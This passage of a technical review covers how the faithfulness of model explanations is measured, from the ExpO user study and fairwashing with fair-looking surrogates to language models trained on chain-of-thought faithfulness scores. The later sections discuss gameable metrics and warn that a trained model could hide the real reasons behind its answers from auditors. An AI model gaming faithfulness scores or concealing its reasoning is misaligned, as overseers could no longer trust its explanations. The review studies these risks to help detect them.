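Plumb and colleagues recruited 60 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each participant saw the ordinary housing model and the ExpO model side by side, starting from the same house, and had to bring each model's predicted price into a target range. At each step, they could change one feature by a fixed amount. LIME's explanation, updated after every step, gave the expected effect of each change on the price.

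The interface hid the feature names, so participants could not rely on what they knew about houses. It also randomised which model appeared first. Each participant completed five rounds with each model. Some rounds took hundreds of steps, probably because of random clicking, so the researchers removed anyone with a round in the longest 1%, leaving 54 people.

| | Ordinary model | ExpO model | No preference |
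|---|---|---|---|
| Average steps to reach the target | 11.45 | 8.00 | – |
| Found its explanations more useful | 11 | 28 | 15 |
| Found it better matched expectations | 11 | 26 | 17 |

The difference in steps was statistically significant (p = 0.001), as were both sets of preferences (p = 0.012 and p = 0.042). A simple program that chose its changes using only the explanations also finished sooner with the ExpO model.

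This is evidence beyond the metric, because ExpO was not trained to reduce the number of steps or to please participants. A participant who follows an explanation makes a prediction about the model, and the next price shows whether it was right. Participants' comments support this reading. One who preferred the ExpO model wrote that it "seemed to do what I expected more often". Most of those who preferred the ordinary model cared about reaching the target range quickly, and Plumb and colleagues suspect that these participants benefited from erratic jumps that happened to land in it.

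Part of the reduction in steps may be unrelated to the explanations. In the five housing examples, the largest coefficient was between 0.43 and 0.47 for the ExpO model and between 0.31 and 0.36 for the ordinary one. If each step changes the price more, participants need fewer steps to reach the same target. Their comments suggest that this does not explain the whole reduction, but a cleaner experiment would have matched the two models on how strongly they respond to changes.

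The study used one housing dataset and a simplified task. Participants could make any change freely, whereas a rejected borrower can pay off a debt but cannot change their age. The task also closely resembles what fidelity measures, since both concern how the output responds to small changes. A study in which people tried to detect discrimination might have produced a different result.

### What better fidelity does not cover

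ExpO controls the model only near the training cases. Plumb and colleagues rescaled features to a standard deviation of 1, then sampled neighbourhoods by adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 for training and 0.1 for measuring fidelity. On the housing data, LIME's error rose only slightly as they widened the neighbourhood used for measuring, so the result does not depend on the exact value of 0.1. But it is little evidence about inputs much further away. In the parabola example, a model equal to $2x-\tfrac56$ between 0.5 and 1.5 could return anything at $x=3$ without raising the penalty for that neighbourhood.

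This matters for protected attributes with two values, such as sex. If half the applicants are women, rescaling puts men and women two standard deviations apart. With noise of 0.5, a sampled input would reach the other sex's value only about once in 30,000 draws. ExpO could therefore make a model almost perfectly linear around each applicant while barely penalising a jump in its predictions between men and women. Switching the attribute directly would be a much better test of whether the model uses sex.

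ExpO also does not stop a developer who wants to mislead and knows which inputs a fidelity test will use. Plumb and colleagues concede that ExpO does not make local explanations less vulnerable to adversarial attack, and that explanations can artificially inflate people's trust in a model. They deliberately did not ask participants about trust. Finding an explanation useful for changing a price is a poor reason to believe that the price is fair, or even correct.

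### Networks that supply their own explanations

In some recent methods, the same network produces both a prediction and its attributions. *Improved Predictive Performance and Interpretability for Mesomorphic Neural Networks* (Hammer, Thambawita and colleagues, 2026) shows why this alone does not make the explanation faithful. The networks in the study generate a new set of weights for each case, which serve as the explanation, then multiply each feature by its weight and add up the results.

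Suppose the correct rule is $x_1+3x_2$ and a case has $x_1=2$ and $x_2=4$, so the answer is 14. Weights of 1 and 3 give 14, but so do weights of 7 and 0. The second explanation omits $x_2$ even though the prediction is exact. The network can produce different weights for the next case, so prediction errors need not reveal the problem. A common penalty that rewards small weights can make this problem worse because it favours solutions with fewer nonzero weights.

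Hammer and colleagues add a penalty similar to ExpO's. They apply the weights from one case to nearby inputs and penalise any difference between the results and the network's predictions. If $x_2$ rises from 4 to 5, the correct answer rises to 17. Weights of 1 and 3 give 17, but weights of 7 and 0 still give 14. They create the nearby inputs by interpolating between real cases. This should produce fewer unrealistic combinations than adding random noise, although a point halfway between two real cases can still be impossible.

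They first tested the method on artificial data generated by a known formula. For one test case, the true effects of the two features were 0.667 and 0.905. The original network gave weights of −0.005 and 0.009, as though neither feature mattered, while the network with the penalty gave 0.656 and 0.913. The two networks' prediction errors were almost equal. This is strong evidence that the original explanation was wrong for that case, because the comparison uses the known formula and not the score that training optimised.

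A wider benchmark gave mixed results. On a dataset with abrupt steps, the penalty reduced the error in predicting the network's response to small changes from 3.95 to 0.13, though that measure is close to the training penalty. The correlation with Shapley values rose from 0.34 to 0.81, about the same as LIME's, but another faithfulness score fell slightly, from 0.76 to 0.72. On a smoother non-linear dataset, the Shapley correlation stayed near zero with or without the penalty. Most differences in how the methods ranked features were within the margin of error. These results don't support Hammer and colleagues' claim that the method "guarantees faithful explanations".

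Alkhatib, Bresson and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction via Shapley Value Regression*, train a network called ViaSHAP to predict through Shapley values. It produces one number $\phi_i(x)$ per feature and adds them up to make its prediction. Training penalises

$$\Bigl(f(x^S)-f(\mathbf 0)-\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i(x)\Bigr)^2$$

for randomly chosen sets of features $S$. In $x^S$, the features outside $S$ take fixed baseline values, and $\mathbf 0$ is the input with every feature at its baseline. The numbers for the features in $S$ should therefore account for the change in output when only those features are known. This makes SHAP explanations much cheaper, since one run of the network gives both the prediction and the attributions.

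Alkhatib and colleagues checked these attributions on 25 datasets by running Kernel SHAP on the trained networks until its estimates settled. For the main version of ViaSHAP, the cosine similarity between the two sets of attributions, which is 1 when they are exactly proportional, was above 0.8 on 20 datasets. The lowest values were 0.47 and 0.53. ViaSHAP's attributions were also closer to the Kernel SHAP values than those of FastSHAP, an earlier method that trains a separate network to estimate SHAP values. On images, the researchers removed or kept the pixels that each method ranked highest, and ViaSHAP again did better.

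These tests go beyond the training score, but they mostly check whether ViaSHAP calculated Shapley values correctly. They do not show which baseline is appropriate or whether inputs with some features set to their baselines are realistic. Alkhatib and colleagues warn that explanations accurate in the Shapley sense may still fail to reflect causal reasoning and could mislead users.

ViaSHAP's penalty also pushes the network towards a sum of separate feature effects, much as ExpO pushes it towards a straight line. The penalty can reach zero on every subset of features only if each feature contributes independently of the others, because no fixed set of numbers can account for an interaction in every subset. Enouen and Liu (2025), in *InstaSHAP*, start from models that are already sums of this kind and train them to give Shapley values in a single pass. They show that the limited range of patterns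 these models can represent also limits SHAP.

Neither Hammer and colleagues nor Alkhatib and colleagues test with human readers in their main experiments, so ExpO's user study remains the more direct evidence of usefulness.

### When other measures do not improve

*SHAP-Guided Regularization in Machine Learning Models* (Saadallah, 2025) adds two SHAP-based penalties to LightGBM, a widely used method for building collections of decision trees. One penalises explanations that spread attribution across many features, and the other penalises unstable explanations. The share of attribution going to the top features rose from 0.86 to 0.89 on five regression datasets and from 0.855 to 0.891 on five classification datasets. Predictions improved slightly.

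Stability did not improve on Saadallah's scale, where higher is better: it went from 0.64 to 0.63 in regression and from 0.865 to 0.860 in classification. The stability penalty also compares every pair of cases, including very different ones, so it favours giving every case the same explanation. The evaluation covers predictive accuracy and these explanation scores but does not test faithfulness separately. A model that relies on fewer features may well be easier to understand, but more concentrated SHAP attributions are not necessarily more accurate.

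*Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* (2023) goes further by training models on metrics that researchers normally use to evaluate explanations. The deletion score, like comprehensiveness, measures how the model's output falls as the highest-ranked pixels are removed, and the insertion score measures how it rises as they are restored. Once a model has been trained on these scores, good results on them show that the training worked, so evidence of faithfulness has to come from a different test.

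An improvement may also be specific to one explanation method. *Evaluating and Improving Graph-based Explanation Methods for Multi-Agent Coordination* (2025) trained multi-agent coordination networks to concentrate their attention weights, which control how much information the network uses from each source. Fidelity improved consistently for the attention-based explainer, but results were mixed for a second explainer, and a third improved on one half of the fidelity measure and got worse on the other. ExpO's gains carried over from LIME to MAPLE, but those two methods have much more in common than these three explainers do.

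The most direct comparison is by Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*. They trained networks to identify three types of brain tumour in 3,064 scans from 233 patients, and penalised the networks when the heatmap explaining a scan did not move with the image as it was flipped or cropped. They measured how well the heatmaps matched radiologists' tumour outlines and, separately, how the network's output changed when they removed or restored the highlighted regions.

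| Measure | Ordinary training | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Hottest point inside the tumour | 27.2% | 36.0% |
| Share of the heatmap inside the tumour | 11.2% | 18.0% |
| Insertion score (higher is better) | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Deletion score (lower is better) | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| Removal of whole regions (higher is better) | 0.57 | 0.57 |

The heatmaps matched the tumours better, but the three measures of faithfulness gave conflicting results. The changes in the insertion and deletion scores were also smaller than the typical variation between groups of patients. Akter and colleagues trained the model to make its heatmaps move consistently with the images, but they did not measure whether this consistency improved. They used one dataset and one random seed.

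On their dataset, a heatmap centred on the tumour can be misleading. Earlier work found that a model can predict the tumour type from other parts of these scans, partly because of how researchers selected the slices. If a network relies on those parts, a faithful heatmap should highlight them, and one centred on the tumour would give a doctor false reassurance.

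## Why a high fidelity score can accompany a misleading explanation

A fidelity score is always an average over a chosen set of inputs. For a surrogate $g$ and a model $f$ that makes yes/no decisions, the usual version is the share of inputs on which the two agree:

$$\text{fidelity}(g)=\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x\in X}\mathbf 1\bigl[g(x)=f(x)\bigr]$$

Here $X$ is the set of inputs chosen for the test. A different choice can change the score from 100% to 0% while the model and the surrogate stay the same.

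Suppose a model returns a, in data where a and b are always equal, and its maker explains it with the surrogate "returns b". The surrogate matches the model on both cases that occur, (0,0) and (1,1), so its fidelity on real data is 100%. It is wrong on (1,0) and (0,1), which never occur, so its fidelity is 0% on those two cases and 50% on all four. If a is a protected attribute and b is a proxy for it, this surrogate hides the model's use of the protected attribute, and measuring agreement on more real cases would never reveal the problem.

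Testing only on perturbed inputs can cause the opposite error. The lender described earlier has a classifier that refuses real applicants if they belong to a protected group, but refuses artificial mixtures of applicants if they have a landline. The surrogate "refuse anyone with a landline" has 100% fidelity on the mixtures. Among real applicants, half are in the group, half have a landline, and the two are unrelated, so the surrogate matches only half of the lender's decisions, which is no better than chance.

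High fidelity on real cases shows that the surrogate can predict the model's decisions for people like those in the test, but the two may still use different features.

### Surrogates chosen to look fair

A company can exploit this without changing its model. In *Fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) imagine a group of people complaining about a company's decisions and demanding an explanation. The company responds with a surrogate called a rule list, a short series of if-then rules in which the first rule that applies determines the decision. Many rule lists may imitate the model reasonably well, and the company shows the complainants one that treats men and women, or black and white defendants, more equally than the model does.

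The researchers trained random forests on the Adult census data and on ProPublica's data about Florida defendants, then searched for rule lists that closely matched the forest and looked fair. They measured unfairness as the gap between two groups in how often they got a given decision. On Adult, the forest's gap between men and women was 13 percentage points among the complainants. The best rule list had a gap of 5.8 points and agreed with the forest on 90.8% of decisions. On the Florida data, the gap between racial groups fell from 17 points to 8, but fidelity was only 74.8%. A surrogate that disagrees with the forest on about a quarter of decisions is a poor explanation, so only the Adult result shows a misleading explanation with high fidelity.

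They also ran FairML, a tool that ranks features by their influence on a model. On the Adult data, gender ranked second for the forest and last for the rule list. On the Florida data, race ranked fifth for the original model and thirteenth for the rule list. FairML presumably described the rule lists correctly, but the original models made the decisions.

In a second experiment, Aïvodji and colleagues looked for a separate surrogate for each rejected woman or black defendant (2,634 people in Adult and 285 in the Florida data) for whom similar people in the data showed a noticeable gap between groups. With the heaviest weight on fairness, they found a surrogate for every one of them that matched the model's decision for that person. On Adult, these surrogates also showed no gap among similar people. These results are easy to achieve because the fidelity test covered only one decision per surrogate.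 A surrogate that rejects everybody matches the model's decision for any rejected applicant and treats all groups equally.

Even a surrogate with good fidelity over a whole group can differ greatly from the model in fairness. Suppose a lender's model approves 30 of 100 men and 17 of 100 women, a gap of 13 points. A surrogate makes the same decisions, except that it refuses three of the approved men and approves four of the refused women. It therefore approves 27 men and 21 women, a gap of only 6 points. It disagrees with the model on 7 of 200 people, so its fidelity is 96.5%. Fidelity depends on the number of disagreements and not on their direction, and here all seven make the lender look fairer.

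The calculation favours the lender even more if one group is small. If women were 10% of the applicants, approving an extra 13% of them would close the gap while changing only 1.3% of all decisions.

### A wider test of the same idea

Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, extended the experiment to four datasets and four types of model (AdaBoost, XGBoost, random forests and deep neural networks). They used three types of surrogate (logistic regression, rule lists and decision trees) and four measures of fairness. For each combination, they looked for the highest-fidelity surrogates at each permitted level of unfairness, and averaged the results over ten random splits of the data.

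The table gives their results for logistic regression surrogates that were at most half as unfair as the model. The gap is the difference between the two groups in how often the model predicts the outcome in question.

| Dataset | People | Groups compared | Model's gap (points) | Surrogate's fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 48,842 | women and men | 16–17 | over 92% |
| Bank marketing | 41,175 | aged 30–60 and others | 9–10 | over 96% |
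| COMPAS | 6,150 | black and white defendants | 24–28 | over 81% |
| Credit card default | 29,986 | women and men | 2–3 | over 90% |

The credit card result means little, because there was almost no gap to hide in the models' predictions. COMPAS is the most demanding case. Fidelity on COMPAS stayed at about 93% or 94% under three of the fairness measures but dropped to between 81% and 84% under equalised odds, which requires the groups to have equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates. That was 11% to 13% below the fidelity of surrogates fitted with no fairness requirement. An auditor could notice such a drop, but only by fitting an unrestricted surrogate for comparison. In the other logistic regression results, the fairness requirement reduced fidelity by at most about 2%.

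Testing the surrogate on people the company did not know about when it chose the explanation mostly failed as a safeguard. The surrogates had similar combinations of fidelity and unfairness on separate test data, so only the minority with a large drop in fidelity would have looked suspicious. The 2019 study had suggested that this test might work, because fidelity was slightly lower on new people.

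The surrogates also often remained accurate when the model changed. On Adult, a surrogate built to explain a neural network had 95% fidelity to that network and 93% to 95% fidelity to the other three types of model. This isn't surprising, because these models agreed with each other on roughly 95% of cases, but it means a company could keep using the same misleading explanation after updating its model.

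Aïvodji and colleagues conclude that neither fidelity nor changes in it reliably detect the manipulation. Their evidence supports this for surrogates that describe a whole model, but they did not test LIME or SHAP attributions. Anyone who can verify a fidelity score must already have the model's decisions for the people in the test. If they also know each person's group, they can calculate the model's own gap and don't need the surrogate's.

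### How much unfairness the same fidelity allows

As an alternative to looking at one surrogate's fidelity, the 2021 study proposes calculating the range of unfairness among all surrogates that fit about equally well. In simplified form, the lower end of the range is

$$\min_{g\in G}\ \text{unfairness}(g)\quad\text{subject to}\quad L(g)\le v$$

where $G$ is the set of permitted surrogates, $L(g)$ measures how badly $g$ imitates the model, and $v$ is the largest error allowed. Replacing the minimum with a maximum gives the upper end. If the lower end is far below the model's own unfairness, the company has plenty of room to mislead. If every good surrogate is about as unfair as the model, it has very little.

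In the example with 200 applicants, each disagreement can move the gap by one point. At 99% fidelity there are two disagreements, so the surrogate's gap could be anywhere from 11 to 15 points. At 93.5% there are 13, so it could be anywhere from 0 to 26. A surrogate with 93.5% fidelity could therefore support almost any claim about this lender's fairness. Real ranges are usually narrower, because the predictions of a logistic regression or a short rule list can't be changed for hand-picked individuals alone.

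Aïvodji and colleagues calculated these ranges for fidelities between 70% and 98%. For logistic regression surrogates of a neural network, the range was wider on Adult than on COMPAS. This matches the earlier experiments, where a fair-looking surrogate with high fidelity was easier to find on Adult.

The range measures how much room a developer has to pick a surrogate that looks fair, but it can't show whether a developer did so deliberately, because an honest one could pick a surrogate from the fair end by accident. It is probably most useful for deciding in advance whether a surrogate of a given type and fidelity should count as evidence about fairness at all.

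### Tests with a known answer

Since a model's true reasons are usually unknown, one way to test explanation methods is to build a model whose reasons are known.

Sippy, Bansal and Weld (2020), in *Data Staining*, did this by planting a rule in the training data. They picked two words at random and gave every review containing both the label that was less common among such reviews. They then trained a classifier on the altered data and checked that it had learned the rule, requiring at least 90% agreement on the affected reviews. If it had, a faithful explanation of an affected review should rank the two words at or near the top.

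The experiment compared LIME, SHAP and a simple greedy method, which removes whichever words change the output most, on film, phone and book reviews. The greedy method was the best or among the best for most of the complex models, even though each planted rule depended on a combination of words and the method does not account for combinations. LIME and SHAP did better on decision trees. These results are not strong evidence that the greedy method is better in general, because the experiment covered only five planted rules for each pairing of dataset and model, with 50 explanations for each rule, and all the rules were of the same simple kind.

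Planting a rule only partly solves the problem of the missing answer, because a model can learn to follow the rule by using a different feature. If the rule depends on feature *a* and the model learns feature *b*, which always equals *a*, a faithful explanation names *b* and fails the test. Sippy and colleagues argue that this penalises every explanation method equally on average, so the scores can still rank methods against each other. That may not hold when the methods differ in how they treat correlated features. In this example, marginal SHAP correctly gives no credit to *a* and fails the test, while conditional SHAP gives *a* half the credit and does better. The problem was probably smaller in Sippy and colleagues' experiments, where the strongest correlation between any two words was 0.62.

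Carmichael and Scheirer (2023), in *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, used models that are sums of separate effects, so the exact contribution of each effect to a decision is known from the model's formula. When an effect depended on two features together, they compared it with the sum of the attributions for those two features. They tested five explanation methods on 2,000 artificial formulas, and on additive models and neural networks trained on real data.

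Error here is the cosine distance between the attributions and the true contributions, which is 0 when the two are exactly proportional. SHAP's average error was at most 0.003 on three datasets about housing, reoffending and credit, and 0.049 on images of handwritten digits. LIME's ranged from 0.062 to 0.949. On the artificial formulas, all the methods got worse as the number of features and interactions grew.

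However, the test favours SHAP, because it defines a contribution much as SHAP does. LIME estimates slopes, which Carmichael and Scheirer convert into contributions by multiplying each slope by the feature's value. Suppose a model computes $x_1^2+x_2$ and a case has $x_1=3$ and $x_2=9$, so each term contributes 9. The slopes very close to this case are 6 and 1, which become contributions of 18 and 9. The cosine distance between these and the test's contributions of 9 and 9 is about 0.05, although LIME has described the model's local behaviour correctly.

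Carmichael and Scheirer compared how well a method's summed attributions predict the model's output with how correct those attributions are. The rank correlation between the two ranged from 0.2 to 1.0 across datasets and models. Each comparison included at most five methods, so the individual figures are imprecise, but Carmichael and Scheirer reasonably conclude that a method can predict accurately without producing faithful explanations. They also argue that a method that fails on simple additive models should not be expected to succeed on more complicated ones. Success on the simple models would not guarantee success elsewhere.

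*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared attributions for 116 internal features of a language model with the effects of adjusting those features. For a linear probe, a simple model that makes predictions from such features, SHAP's attributions had a correlation of 0.26 with the size of the effects and about −0.05 with their direction. The probe's own weights had a correlation of 0.41 with direction. A test that measured only the size of the effects would therefore make SHAP look moderately faithful, even though its attributions were almost uncorrelated with their direction.

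### Why measures of faithfulness disagree

Shanklin and colleagues show that many measures of faithfulness have the same three components. There is a set of comparisons, meaning the altered inputs whose outputs will be compared with the original output. There is an assessment, which is a rule for judging whether each comparison supports the explanation. Finally, there is an aggregation, which combines the assessments into one number, usually by averaging. In symbols,

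$$\text{Faith}(e;x,s)=\mathcal A_{\omega\sim\nu}\bigl[\ell(\omega;s)\bigr]$$

where $e$ is the explanation, $x$ the input, $s$ the model's score, $\nu$ the distribution of comparisons $\omega$, $\ell$ the assessment and $\mathcal A$ the aggregation. They rewrite eight existing measures in this form.

For infidelity, the comparisons might remove one feature at a time, the assessment is the squared error, and the aggregation is the mean. Comprehensiveness uses a single comparison that deletes all the highest-ranked features. Sufficiency keeps only those features and measures how far the score falls, so a smaller fall is better.

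Their proof that these measures conflict uses a four-feature model that scores 20 when all four features are present. Removing feature 1, 2, 3 or 4 alone lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 or 1 respectively. The table compares three explanations of this score.

| | Explanation A | Explanation B | Explanation C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributions for features 1 to 4 | 12, 3, 2, 1 | 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2, 1, 4, 3 |
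| Two highest-ranked features | 1 and 2 | 2 and 3 | 3 and 4 |
| Infidelity (lower is better) | **0** | 25.5 | 28 |
| Sufficiency (lower is better) | 19 | **13** | 14 |
| Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | 14 | 15 | **19** |

Explanation A exactly matches the effect of removing each feature, so its infidelity is zero. But features 1 and 2 contribute little without the others. The model scores only 1 with those two alone, so A has the worst sufficiency. It scores 7 with features 2 and 3 alone, so B has the best. Deleting features 3 and 4 also leaves only 1 and 2, which lowers the score by 19, so C has the best comprehensiveness. The measures disagree because the features interact, and each measure correctly describes a different aspect of the interaction.

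Aggregation can also matter. Doubling all of A's attributions would raise its infidelity from 0 to 39.5, the worst of the three. A measure based on the correlation between attributions and changes in output would still give A a perfect score, because correlation does not depend on scale.

Shanklin and colleagues argue that better measurement would not remove such conflicts. A list of important features could mean that the decision depends on them or that they are enough to produce it, and the explanation does not specify which. Their analysis covers only measures that compare a fixed model's outputs on different inputs, not those that retrain the model.

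A fidelity score can also depend on what replaces a removed feature. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) shows that the ranking of explanation methods on insertion and deletion scores is highly sensitive to what replaces removed pixels, such as noise or a plausible reconstruction of the missing area. A developer who tried several replacements and reported only the best score could make a favoured method look more faithful without improving it.

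### When a better score means a better explanation

Optimising a fidelity score can still be useful. In the two-feature example, a surrogate with 100% fidelity on all four combinations must return a, as the model does, so optimising fidelity on those inputs would lead to the right explanation. Whether this works in practice depends on which inputs are tested, what else could raise the score, and whether other evidence confirms the improvement.

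The test inputs need to match the reader's question. Shanklin and colleagues give an example about loan refusal notices. A short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together raise an applicant's risk score by 4, but neither has any effect alone. Missed payments raise it by 3 and recent credit inquiries by 2.5. Shapley values split the joint effect equally, giving 2 to each of the first two features, so a notice with room for two reasons lists missed payments and inquiries. Yet correcting an error in the record of credit use would lower the risk score by 4, more than correcting an error in either of the listed items. The notice would still do well on a metric that rewards agreement with Shapley values, even if the applicant wants to know which error to look for first.

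Removing one feature at a time would answer her question here, but it is not always the right test. If either of two problems were enough to trigger a penalty, correcting only one would change nothing, so the test would show no effect for either.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* adds that the model should have been trained on the kind of altered input used in the test, or explicitly adjusted for it. Otherwise, a change in output may only reflect erratic behaviour on unfamiliar inputs. This requirement is sensible for an honest developer, but a dishonest one could satisfy it by training a classifier to behave harmlessly on altered inputs. The resulting explanations could then predict the classifier's behaviour on those inputs very well.

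It should also be difficult to raise the score without making the explanation more accurate. Sarpong and Commey note that some researchers score faithfulness by checking whether attributions add up to the change in output, which SHAP attributions do by design. In fairwashing, the company keeps fidelity high while choosing among surrogates for a different purpose, so requiring a high score does not stop it.

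Finally, the gain should be confirmed with a separate check that a misleading explanation could fail. ExpO's results are fairly convincing here because they carried over to a second explanation method and to people trying to predict the model's behaviour. Testing on new data alone may not be enough. Aïvodji and colleagues' surrogates kept their high fidelity on new people, but comparing the Adult rule list's gap of 5.8 points with the model's own 13 would have shown that the list was misleading.

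## Language models optimised for faithfulness scores

A language model can write out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, before answering, or justify its answer afterwards. Like a LIME or SHAP explanation, this text can be convincing and still misdescribe what the answer depended on, so researchers have devised scores to measure its faithfulness. They have also trained models directly on these scores, one at a time. If each score measured faithfulness, training on one should usually raise the others.

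### Raising one score at a time

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran this test in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, using a framework called FaithMATE. They used three small open models (Gemma3-4B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B) and two sets of multiple-choice questions, OpenBookQA on science and LogiQA on logic. They measured faithfulness in six ways.

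| Score | What the researchers do | Sign of faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Early Answering | Cut the reasoning off before it reaches the answer | The original answer becomes less likely |
| Adding Mistake | Put an error into one step and let the model continue | The original answer becomes less likely |
| Filler Token | Replace the reasoning with meaningless symbols | The original answer becomes less likely |
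| Paraphrasing | Reword the first part and let the model continue | The answer stays the same |
| CC-SHAP | Use Shapley values to find which input words contributed to the answer and which to the reasoning | The two sets of contributions match |
| Unlearning | Make the model unlearn the knowledge behind one step | The answer changes |

For the first three metrics, the score is the fall in the probability of the original answer, so a drop from 0.9 to 0.6 gives a score of 0.3. The unlearning score is the share of steps whose removal changes the answer. Sun and colleagues call this metric parametric because it alters the model's parameters, and they call the other five contextual.

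To raise one faithfulness score, they sampled several chains of thought for each question, kept the highest- and lowest-scoring ones, and trained the model either to imitate the best chain or to prefer it to the worst. CC-SHAP was too slow to train on, so they used it only for evaluation.

They define the gain transfer from score $i$ to score $j$ as

$$\delta(f_i,f_j)=f_j(c')-f_j(c)$$

where $c$ is a chain of thought from the original model and $c'$ is one from the model trained on score $i$. A positive value means that training on $i$ also improved $j$. The table shows the average scores for Llama on OpenBookQA.

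| Trained on | Early Answering | Adding Mistake | Filler Token | Paraphrasing (best is 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No faithfulness score | 0.121 | 0.097 | 0.155 | −0.022 |
| Early Answering | 0.148 | 0.122 | 0.154 | −0.004 |
| Adding Mistake | 0.119 | 0.191 | 0.163 | −0.038 |
| Filler Token | 0.167 | 0.138 | 0.179 | −0.011 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.150 | 0.097 | 0.175 | −0.012 |

Training on Filler Token raised the Early Answering score from 0.121 to 0.167, a larger gain than training on Early Answering itself produced. Training on Adding Mistake nearly doubled the Adding Mistake score but slightly lowered the Early Answering score and moved the Paraphrasing score further from zero.

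Across all models, datasets and training methods, training on one of the four text-altering scores improved another of the four in 96 of 144 cases. If training had no effect, about half the cases would improve by chance, so some of the gain does transfer. The clearest conflict was that training on Adding Mistake worsened Paraphrasing in 8 of 12 cases. Twelve cases are too few to establish this, since at least eight would get worse about a fifth of the time if either outcome were equally likely. But a conflict is plausible, because a model scores better on Paraphrasing by ignoring changes to its reasoning that preserve the meaning, and better on the other three by reacting to changes.

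Training on the unlearning score improved contextual scores in 47 of 55 cases (85%), and training on contextual scores improved the unlearning score in 40 of 48 (83%). Sun and colleagues conclude that the unlearning score is the more reliable target. But the two rates are close, and the first leaves out one configuration of Llama on LogiQA, so they are weak evidence that either target is better. A better argument for the unlearning score is that training on it improved contextual scores more often than training on one contextual score improved the others. The gains were small. Even training directly on the unlearning score raised it by only about 0.05 on OpenBookQA, on a scale from 0 to 1.

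Sun and colleagues also merged pairs of trained Llama models by combining their parameter changes. Merging the models trained on Early Answering and Filler Token raised both scores to about 0.38, more than double what either model scored alone. However, all six merged models did worse on Paraphrasing than the original model. The merged models may rely more on their reasoning, or they may change their answers more readily after any change to the text. The second possibility would also raise the three scores that increase when a change to the text alters the answer, without making the reasoning a better account of the answer.

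Some of the chains improved noticeably. Before training, Qwen chose a spa trip as a good strategy to improve health but wrote that a spa's benefits might not amount to better health. After training, it made the same choice and cited a fact supplied with the question, that rest is good for health. The new reasoning supports the correct answer but may still have played no part in the model's choice.

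Sun and colleagues acknowledge that, without knowing the model's true reasoning, "there is currently no gold metric for measuring faithfulness". They say their study measures how far the scores agree under training and does not validate any of them.

### Scores that reward uninformative explanations

Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025) ask in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* whether an explanation can score well while conveying nothing about the model's reasons. They start with the counterfactual test, which inserts a word into a question and checks whether the answer changes. If the answer changes, a faithful explanation should mention the word.

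In one of their examples, a model was given a text about a man sweeping the ground and another person entering a building, and had to predict whether the man was outdoors. It predicted with 99.8% confidence that the text left this open. When the researchers changed "building" to "greyish building", it predicted with 93.8% confidence that he was outdoors. The model's explanation failed the test because it mentioned only the sweeping.

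The test counts a word as influential if it changed the answer, and the score is the share of influential words that the explanation mentions. A model can get a perfect score by repeating the whole question in every explanation.

Siegel and colleagues call a score α-gameable if some model can reach α on it, given unlimited test data, even though its mentions of inserted words are statistically independent of whether those words changed its answer. They prove that the counterfactual test is 1-gameable, using an imaginary model that answers at random and repeats its input. They also prove that tests based on correlation are at most 0-gameable. One of these, the phi-CCT, is the correlation between whether an explanation mentions a word and whether the word changed the answer:

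$$\phi=\frac{\sqrt{k}\,(t-u)}{\sqrt{(kt+u)\,\bigl(k(1-t)+1-u\bigr)}}$$

Here $t$ is the share of influential words that the explanations mention, $u$ is the share of other words they mention, and $k$ is the ratio of influential words to other words. If mentions are independent of influence, $t$ equals $u$ and the score is 0.

Correlation has a different weakness because it depends on how often inserted words change the answer. Suppose 20 of 1,000 inserted words do so. A model mentions 50% of these influential words and 5% of the others when asked to be concise, and 90% and 30% when asked to be comprehensive. The concise explanations score 0.27 and the comprehensive ones 0.18. If half the inserted words were influential, the same percentages would give 0.50 and 0.61, so the comprehensive explanations would score higher. Influential insertions are rare in practice (1.4% for one model and dataset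 in the study), so correlation tends to favour short explanations.

The replacement metric, F-AUROC, avoids this by combining explanations of different lengths. It plots $t$ against $u$ for each length, adds the points for mentioning nothing and mentioning everything, and measures the area under the outline of the points. In the example the area is 0.85, regardless of how many inserted words are influential. Siegel and colleagues prove that explanations unrelated to influence score 0.5, the lowest possible value.

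These proofs rule out only some ways of gaming the metric. They cover only models whose mentions are completely independent of influence, in the limit of unlimited data, and they assume that mentions vary. If a model repeats its entire input, $t$ and $u$ are both 1 and the formula for $\phi$ gives 0/0, so whoever runs the test has to define it as 0 in that case.

A model can also score above the floor even if its explanations don't give the real reasons for its answers. If strange words tend to change its answers, and its explanations tend to mention strange words, the mentions will correlate with the changes. Siegel and colleagues found that larger and more capable models scored higher on every test, but caution that such models may simply solve ordinary problems in ways people find plausible.

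They did not train models on these scores, but they warn that a model trained this way could learn to discuss only adjectives and adverbs, because the tests insert no other kinds of word. They also warn that a model trained to please human raters as well could learn to give faithful explanations except where people would disapprove of its real reasons, which are the cases an auditor looking for discrimination most needs to see.

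### Testing the scores on models with edited beliefs

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, tested the scores themselves by creating explanations whose faithfulness they knew, at least in principle. They made two versions of a language model that give the same answer for different reasons. For the question "Is Rihanna a singer?", they changed her occupation to researcher in one version and to lawyer in the other. Both versions should answer no, but the explanation "she is a researcher" is faithful only to the first.

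A good score should rate the faithful explanation higher. The diagnosticity of a score $\mathcal F$ is the share of pairs in which it does:

$$D(\mathcal F)=\frac{1}{|Z|}\sum_{(u,v)\in Z}\mathbf 1\bigl[\mathcal F(u)>\mathcal F(v)\bigr]$$

where $Z$ is the set of pairs, $u$ the faithful explanation and $v$ the unfaithful one. Guessing gives 0.5. The table covers the five scores for chains of thought that FaithMATE also used, with results for Qwen2.5-7B first and Gemma-2-9B second.

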